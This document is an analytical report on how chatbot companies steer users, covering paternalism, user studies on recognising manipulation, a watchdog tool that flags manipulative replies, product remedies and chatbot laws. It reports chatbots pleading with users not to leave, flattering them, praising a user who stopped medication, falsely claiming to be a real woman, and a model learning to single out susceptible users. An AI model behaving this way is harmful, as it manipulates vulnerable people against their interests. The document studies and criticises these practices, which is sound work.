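Vulnerability also affects how easy it is to opt out. Sunstein and Thaler say that the mildest forms of their approach impose only trivial costs on people who want something else. Four levels of menus may be trivial for a software engineer at noon but a serious obstacle for someone in the middle of a panic attack. A company that relies on the cafeteria argument has to judge how hard opting out is for the people actually using the product at the time.

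A special standard for vulnerable users faces two serious objections. It can treat distressed adults as unfit to make their own decisions, and it gives companies a reason to inspect everyone's conversations for signs of vulnerability. In the simulations of training on user feedback, a model learned to identify susceptible users and treat them worse, so the ability to detect vulnerability is itself dangerous.

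When a safer design takes almost nothing away from other users, the company can avoid both objections by giving it to everybody. For example, a chatbot can let every user leave with an ordinary goodbye, since cheerful users lose very little by it. Treating users differently makes more sense when the difference between them matters a lot, as when someone describes a plan to kill themselves. If the chatbot gave a crisis number after every minor complaint, people would stop reading it.

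### Is it paternalistic to steer people towards human help?

Steering by design is paternalistic in Sunstein and Thaler's sense if it is meant to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. They use the word descriptively, and think even committed libertarians should accept this kind of influence if people remain free to refuse.

Sunstein and Thaler's case for steering rests on evidence that people often choose badly by their own standards. In one study, employees compared the likely retirement incomes from three unlabelled investment portfolios, including their own and one that matched their colleagues' median choice. Only 20% preferred their own to the median. Sunstein and Thaler expect people to choose worst where they have little experience or information. They contrast ice-cream flavours, which most people choose well, with medical treatments. Deciding whether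 a low mood needs a doctor is much more like choosing a treatment than choosing a flavour.

The fact that people may choose badly doesn't mean a chatbot company would choose better for them. Someone who has seen three therapists and got worse with each knows something the company doesn't. The company may also have its own reasons for recommending a helpline, such as avoiding a lawsuit. Asking the user whether there is anyone they would like to talk to leaves room for the answer "I've tried that", unlike telling them to seek professional help.

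A good aim doesn't excuse every method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would probably forgive the friend, but an honest way of helping her would still have been better. If a chatbot wrote, "I'll be so sad if you don't call your sister", it would be using the same tactic as a guilt-laden goodbye, though for a better cause. It could instead remind the user that the sister had asked them to call.

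Sometimes the charge of paternalism doesn't apply. If a user asks in a calm moment to be reminded of their sister whenever they are upset, the later reminder carries out their own decision. Refusing to continue until the user calls someone would be different because it removes an option, which the cafeteria argument doesn't support.

### When the chatbot is the only help

A company could use someone's lack of alternatives to defend the features that critics dislike. It could argue that the user has nobody else, that the chatbot does them some good, and that they would have nothing if they left. On this argument, a design that persuades them to stay is good for them, so the company is entitled to use it.

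Some users have nobody else, given the gaps in care described earlier. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* wished she had a person to talk to and said she didn't. But a company can't easily tell her apart from someone who has a friend asleep in the next room or an appointment on Monday, and the circumstances of a few users can't justify a feature that goes to everyone. A user's circumstances also change, and a chatbot that is good at keeping users may make that change less likely.

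It is also plausible that the chatbot does them some good, at least for short-term relief, but that doesn't mean more use does more good. A different participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* said that a chatbot's continual questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist afterwards resolved the matter.

The argument fails most clearly in claiming that a user who leaves will have nothing, which confuses ending a conversation with losing the service. A free chatbot will still be available tomorrow, so a user who says goodbye at 2 a.m. gives up only the next hour with it and might use that hour to sleep. The argument would have some force against a company that planned to close the service or suddenly change a companion's personality. It supports keeping the service reliable and giving people plenty of warning before such changes.

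A user's lack of alternatives may even count against retention tactics, because competition doesn't protect people who can't go elsewhere. *Engagement-Optimized Care* describes such use as a constrained choice and warns against reading it as trust or acceptance. Similarly, a landlord whose tenants can't move has more reason than others to fix the heating, because the tenants' staying shows little about whether they are satisfied.

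The opposing argument is that caring for someone means wanting them to do well, which includes being able to cope alone. Good care therefore makes itself less necessary. Retention tactics aim to keep people, so a product that uses them isn't offering care. In support, *Engagement-Optimized Care* points out that clinicians space sessions so that patients can absorb what was discussed and develop ways of coping in between. A chatbot that always asks another question doesn't give users that time.

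This argument is better, but it is too broad. People never stop needing some kinds of good care. A person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin for life, and we don't consider a friendship a failure because it lasts. For a housebound widower who enjoys an hour's conversation every evening, needing it less might just mean having less of something he likes. Also, therapy sessions are a week apart partly because therapists are expensive and busy, so a week isn't necessarily the best interval.

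Keeping users doesn't always conflict with caring for them. Patients return to a good doctor, and a helpful chatbot will keep some users even if it isn't designed to. A therapist paid by the session has a financial reason to prolong treatment, and a chatbot company may have a similar reason to prolong use. But therapists, unlike chatbot companies, have professional duties that forbid prolonging treatment for money.

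A narrower principle withstands these objections: someone who offers care shouldn't create or prolong a need for their own benefit. This principle allows the widower his hour of conversation but rules out making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. It also provides a test of a company's sincerity. Suppose a new version of a chatbot helps people sleep or make up with their families, and they use it half as much as a result. A company that cares for its users would release that version. If it withdrew the version because usage had fallen, it would find it hard to keep describing its product as care.

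The two arguments conflict only when someone has no other help and benefits from every extra conversation. Even then, the company doesn't need to plead or tease, because it can ask whether the person would like a message tomorrow evening and send one if they agree.

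## Do safeguards and laws reduce the steering?

A company may keep more users by pleading with them to stay than by asking what they want. Unless the company changes the product or a law forces it to, users have to notice the tactic and resist it themselves.

### Can users protect themselves?

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29, many with a background in computing. (This is not the Shi whose team studied emotional support.) Each participant read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply to the same message. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

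Participants objected more often to blatant cases than to subtle ones. Of the 34 participants, 31 objected when a chatbot playing a Disney princess turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and 31 objected when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting with a list of products to buy. Only 19 objected to a padded answer to a simple coding question, and 17 to excessive flattery. These subtler habits are also the ones people are most likely to encounter in an ordinary chatbot.

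Participants often mistook manipulation for ordinary help. In one scenario, the user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path. The neutral reply suggests talking to a doctor, while the manipulative one praises the user's courage. One participant found the praise "heart-warming" until she read the other reply and realised that stopping the medication might be dangerous. People also missed manipulation when they had got the answer they came for, or when they trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement. Self-rated knowledge of AI was not consistently linked to spotting manipulation.

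The study gives two different recognition rates. Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases (82.9%) by one count, and an average of about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%) by the other. The higher rate may include people who recognised a pattern only after the interviewer explained it. For flattery, 17 people noticed the pattern, but a later figure for those who recognised it is based on 25 people.

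The figure for everyday use is probably lower than 68%, because users don't see an honest reply beside a manipulative one and aren't asked about the difference. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 18.4% of the cases where they had recognised the manipulation. The figure was 1 in 31 for product recommendations, but 10 in 19 for a summary of a paywalled article, where the supposed manipulation was that the chatbot hid its source. Wanting that summary is understandable, and reflects attitudes to copyright more than resistance to influence.

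Some participants had a plan for resisting, such as telling the chatbot that they didn't want to buy anything. Others felt helpless, including one who said that "the only thing I can do is not use it".

### A dog that barks at flattery

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a program that monitors a conversation for flattery, favouritism towards a brand, claims to have human feelings or memories, topics introduced without the user asking, and harmful advice. A cartoon dog beside the chat barks when the program detects one of these. The program uses a separate model for detection, so it doesn't rely on the chatbot to monitor itself.

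The researchers randomly assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Everyone used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then research a work presentation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be manipulative in 10 of its 28 replies. In one of these, it described one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence, although the first cost more and had lower ratings.

One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups had the barking dog, which named the suspected pattern and displayed a question meant to make them reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type an answer before continuing.

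| Group | Followed the manipulative suggestions | Flagged the manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning they had to answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The dismissable warning reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, and only the group with this warning differed significantly from the group without help. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28 points for the reduction. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who had the warning.

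The ranking of the four kinds of help is much less certain. The briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two kinds of warning didn't differ significantly. With 30 people per group, the study can't show that a warning works better than a briefing. It also doesn't support the team's prediction that a warning would work best if people had to answer it.

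People in the study could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern. No kind of help significantly increased flagging, the study's main outcome, and 80% of people never flagged a manipulative message. Those who had the dog may have seen little point in flagging a reply it had already barked at. But they also reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards, so a warning can apparently change people's choices without leaving them feeling manipulated.

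It is harder to say how much manipulation the warning prevented. Every group talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have accepted the same suggestions from an honest one. The compliance measure also covers only the manipulative replies, so it wouldn't show whether the warning made people reject good advice as well.

The program also gave too many false warnings. In the group that could dismiss it, it caught about 8.7 of the 10 scripted manipulations but also flagged about 4 of the 18 ordinary replies, so nearly a third of its warnings were false. That share would be higher in a conversation with less manipulation. If 10 in 100 replies were manipulative, the same error rates would produce about 9 correct warnings and 20 false ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people start to ignore repeated warnings, although varying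 a warning's appearance slows this down.

### Changing the product

A company can remove a steering tactic for all its users, including those who would never install a watchdog. Joshi and colleagues recommend many such changes but did not test them, so evidence on whether they work has to come from other studies.

The best-supported remedy is for chatbots to let users leave without guilt or simulated distress. Joshi and colleagues want companies to do this, and De Freitas's experiments suggest that it would make leaving easier. Adding natural stopping points before the user says goodbye is less straightforward, because some closing questions are useful.

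Joshi and colleagues also want settings to protect privacy by default, with companies training only on chats from people who opt in. Because people tend to keep defaults, this would almost certainly reduce the number of chats that companies collect. It would also leave out people who would have agreed if asked. Asking at sign-up, with no answer preselected, avoids relying on inertia in either direction. In the organ donation experiment, asking this way produced far more agreement than an opt-in default did. But it works best for one or two important settings, because someone who has to answer 15 questions before sending a first message will probably click through them without reading.

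Joshi and colleagues are less clear about simulated emotion. In their executive summary, they ask companies to make role-play and simulated emotion opt-in. In their detailed recommendations, they ask for an easy way to opt out and for an unemotional version that might be the default. These proposals would have very different effects if most people never change the setting.

In the British warmth trial, people liked colder models less and became less attached to them, but their emotional health was no better after a month. This suggests that an unemotional default would have similar effects, so the case for making simulated emotion opt-in depends on protecting a minority who might be seriously harmed, or on the principle that people should choose an artificial friend deliberately. The case is also stronger for new users than for existing ones, who could lose a companion's familiar manner overnight,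 as happened with GPT-4o.

Usage summaries would show people how long and how often they talk to a chatbot, and about what. This could help someone who thinks they spend 20 minutes a day with a companion but spends two hours. It would help less if they already know and can't stop. To list the topics, the company would also have to analyse conversations that users may not want analysed. A company could test summaries by showing them to a random half of its users, then comparing how much time each half spent with the chatbot a month later and how satisfied they were with that time.

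### Reminding people that it is a machine

A reminder that a chatbot isn't human is most useful to someone who has been misled. Joshi and colleagues describe how Meta's chatbot repeatedly told a 76-year-old man that it was a real woman and gave him an address to visit. A clear notice from the company contradicting this claim might have helped him.

Many people, like the teenagers in the Reddit study, already know that their companion is an AI. Joshi and colleagues accept that dark patterns can still influence them.

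A reminder may also come at a bad moment, since a pop-up on a fixed timer will often appear when someone is mid-thought. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people ignored warnings less often when the warnings didn't interrupt what they were doing.

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI could backfire. A person who has just written that nobody cares about them might take "You are talking to an AI" as confirmation. Someone who chose a chatbot because they feared human judgement might confide more. Both effects are hypothetical. The AI Watchdog experiment doesn't show whether they occur, because its warnings were about manipulation and its participants were planning a holiday and a presentation.

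A suitable trial would randomly assign consenting users to a permanent label, occasional pop-ups or neither. It would measure users' distress, how much they disclose and how long they stay. The researchers should report results for lonely users separately, since a reminder that is harmless on average could still hurt them.

### The break reminder in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's suggestion to take a break is an example of a safeguard whose design may defeat its purpose. "Keep chatting" is the prominent button in the pop-up, and the option to leave isn't styled or worded as an exit. Joshi and colleagues classify the pop-up as "Reduced Friction", a pattern in which an interface makes one option easier than another, and compare it to websites where accepting cookies is easy but declining them takes several steps.

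The criticism describes the screen accurately, but Joshi and colleagues did not measure which buttons people press. The pop-up may still help if the benefit comes from the interruption rather than the buttons. If people dismiss it by reflex, redesigning the buttons may achieve little.

An experiment would need one group with no pop-up, one with the current design and one with equally prominent buttons marked "Continue" and "Stop for now". Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 in 100 people stop within five minutes without a pop-up, 14 with the current one and 25 with equal buttons. OpenAI could truthfully claim that its reminder helps people stop, but critics could reply that the current design loses almost three-quarters of the benefit that equal buttons would provide.

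The researchers should also check whether people stay off the app, since someone who stops at 2 a.m. and reopens it ten minutes later has hardly had a break. Stopping is also the wrong outcome if the person was asking about chest pain.

### What the laws reach

Many chatbot laws cover only one or two of the features that might steer people. The table lists some of the main laws, along with draft rules from China.

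| Rule | What it covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques that distort decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | AI systems generally |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | AI systems that interact with people |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | Online platforms |
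| New York's 2025 law | A notice at the start, and every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human | AI companions |
| California's SB 243 | Break reminders every three hours for minors | Companion chatbots |
| Utah's 2025 law | Advertising in the chat, and the sale of users' data | Mental-health chatbots |
| Illinois's 2025 law | Therapy provided by AI without a licensed professional | Therapy services |
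| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Pause reminders after two hours, and an exit that the provider must not obstruct | Human-like AI services |

The European ban on manipulation is broad, but its conditions are hard to meet. A regulator must show that a technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they decided differently as a result, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. A "one more thing" reply that keeps someone chatting for 82 seconds would probably fail the last condition. An AI companion that threatens suicide when its user leaves would be a much stronger case. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but the same harm condition applies.

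The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission issue guidance on designs that give some choices more prominence than others, as ChatGPT's break reminder does. However, this part of the Act applies to online platforms, which store users' material and spread it to the public, and a chatbot that replies privately to one person doesn't obviously qualify. The Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to deal with dark patterns and addictive design more widely, but it isn't law yet.

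In the United States, most of the legislative activity is in the states. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report to Virginia's legislature from its Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Many proposals follow SB 243, which also requires companion services to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and bars sexually explicit material for users they know are minors.

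SB 243 was stronger before California passed it. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes that industry had requested, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. An earlier version required companies to take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals. That provision directly targeted engagement, whereas the break reminder interrupts use every three hours without changing the product's underlying design.

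Character.AI's users spent an average of about two hours a day on the app, so a typical user would never have seen a reminder that appears after three hours, even after doing all their chatting in one sitting. The rule mainly reaches people with extremely long sessions, who may need the reminder most but may also be the least likely to obey it.

State laws often focus on minors, partly for political reasons. JCOTS notes that a White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. By August 2026, Congress had passed no chatbot law, though the House had approved the KIDS Act, which would require break reminders for minors after three hours. Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require a similar reminder but would stop states from passing their own laws on the same matters, so a weak national rule could replace stronger state ones.

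In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer regulator, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they assess the safety of their companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The inquiry doesn't prohibit any feature, but through it the commission could obtain the internal targets and test results that outsiders need to judge whether a company intended to steer its users.

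### Features or content?

JCOTS advises Virginia to regulate design features rather than content. A design rule might forbid an exit that is harder to use than the button for continuing, whatever the conversation is about, while a content rule forbids certain replies, such as those that encourage self-harm.

The two bills that led to the report show why the choice matters. House Bill 635 would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were *capable* of encouraging things such as violence, drug use or self-harm. Because a language model's replies vary, few companies could prove that their product never would. Senate Bill 796 would have required companies to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk. This requirement is less precise than it sounds, because researchers don't agree on how to measure dependence. A company would also have to monitor everyone's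 conversations to look for it.

JCOTS prefers a set of requirements that an inspector could check more easily:

- a break reminder every two hours for all users
- a usage summary at the end of each session
- an exit that is no harder to use than the option to stay
- a default model with limited sycophancy and no human-like behaviour, such as simulated empathy
- follow-up questions and intimate conversation only for people who turn them on

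It would apply these rules to all chatbots, because people use chatbots for companionship even when companies don't sell them as companions. JCOTS cites a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which ChatGPT was the most popular "companion". *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) similarly calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". That report came from a workshop Stanford organised with Anthropic, which makes a general-purpose chatbot and so has a stake in how widely the rules apply.

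Companion apps may also warrant stricter rules than other chatbots. JCOTS cites a study of 25 chatbots in which general-purpose products responded appropriately to more than 80% of simulated teenage emergencies, compared with 22.2% for companion products. A law that sets the same requirements for all chatbots could be too lax for the riskiest products and still burden low-risk ones, such as a shop's returns assistant.

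JCOTS would deal with the returns assistant by exempting some products with built-in limits, such as chatbots that can't continue a relationship from one conversation to the next. This exemption looks less safe given the British trial, in which warmth had a clear effect on attachment but memory had little. A very warm chatbot with no memory between conversations could be exempt despite having the feature that affected attachment more.

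A chatbot's features are hard to separate from its content because its design consists largely of what it writes. A message such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" is both text and an obstacle to leaving. Laws that limit sycophancy or simulated empathy also regulate words, even if they describe these behaviors as product settings.

### Speech, innovation and proof

Laws that limit steering face a free-speech objection. JCOTS reports a continuing debate over whether the First Amendment to the US Constitution covers what chatbots write. The amendment also protects a right to listen, so an adult might claim a right to hear a jealous AI companion plead. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI declined to rule, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

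Rules on buttons, billing and stored data should be easier to defend than rules on what a character says. A default is also easier to defend than a ban, since an adult who wants the jealous companion can still turn it on. But this doesn't settle how much protection adults should have. Linthicum reports that participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how much emotional intimacy companies should allow and where protection becomes paternalism.

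The objection that regulation slows innovation is partly about cost, since a large company can add reminders, parental controls and incident reports more easily than a team of three can. Senate Bill 796 would have covered only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, which would have spared small firms but left their users without its protections. A detailed rule could also become outdated. A two-hour pop-up makes sense for someone typing at a screen, but makes less sense for someone who speaks to an assistant on and off all day.

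Broad bans are harder to enforce than narrow rules because violations are harder to prove. To enforce Europe's ban on manipulation, a regulator has to show an effect on decisions and a link to serious harm, which researchers struggle to do even with randomised trials. A regulator can check whether an exit button works in a minute, but a company can satisfy a narrow rule like this without steering people any less. For example, ChatGPT's pop-up would presumably count as a break reminder under many such laws, regardless of how large its "Keep chatting" button is.

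JCOTS concedes there is little evidence that particular features cause harm across the population. It argues for acting anyway, because some people have suffered extreme harm, voluntary promises did little to make social media safer, and waiting for proof has its own downsides. This is a good argument for rules that take almost nothing from anyone, such as a ban on guilt-laden goodbyes, but a weaker one for rules that remove something many people value. For example, a law that made AI companions cold would hurt lonely adults who benefit from their warmth.

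### Finding out whether the rules work

JCOTS calls the available remedies "untested policy solutions". It sets out what the state laws require but gives no data on whether they have changed how long people stay, what they disclose or whom they turn to for help. Most of these laws are also very new, including SB 243, which took effect in January 2026.

If Virginia passes a law, JCOTS recommends reviewing it after one year, using companies' risk assessments, incident reports and user complaints. These records would reveal some failures, but they can't show whether the law reduced steering. For example, a rise in crisis referrals could mean that more users were in danger, that the software had become better at detecting danger, or that it was sending helpline numbers to people who didn't need them.

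States adopt their laws at different times, so researchers could compare how chatbots behave in states with and without a given rule. They could open accounts in both, send the same messages before and after the rule takes effect, and count how often the chatbot pleads with users not to leave or hints at something more to keep them talking. If a company changed its product nationwide, the comparison would show no difference between states even if the law had worked.

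A legislature could get clearer evidence on break reminders by requiring large providers to test them. Providers would randomly assign consenting adults to get a reminder after one, two or three hours, or no reminder, and give the results to independent researchers. With millions of users, a few months would be enough to learn whether any of the reminders leads people to go to bed earlier.
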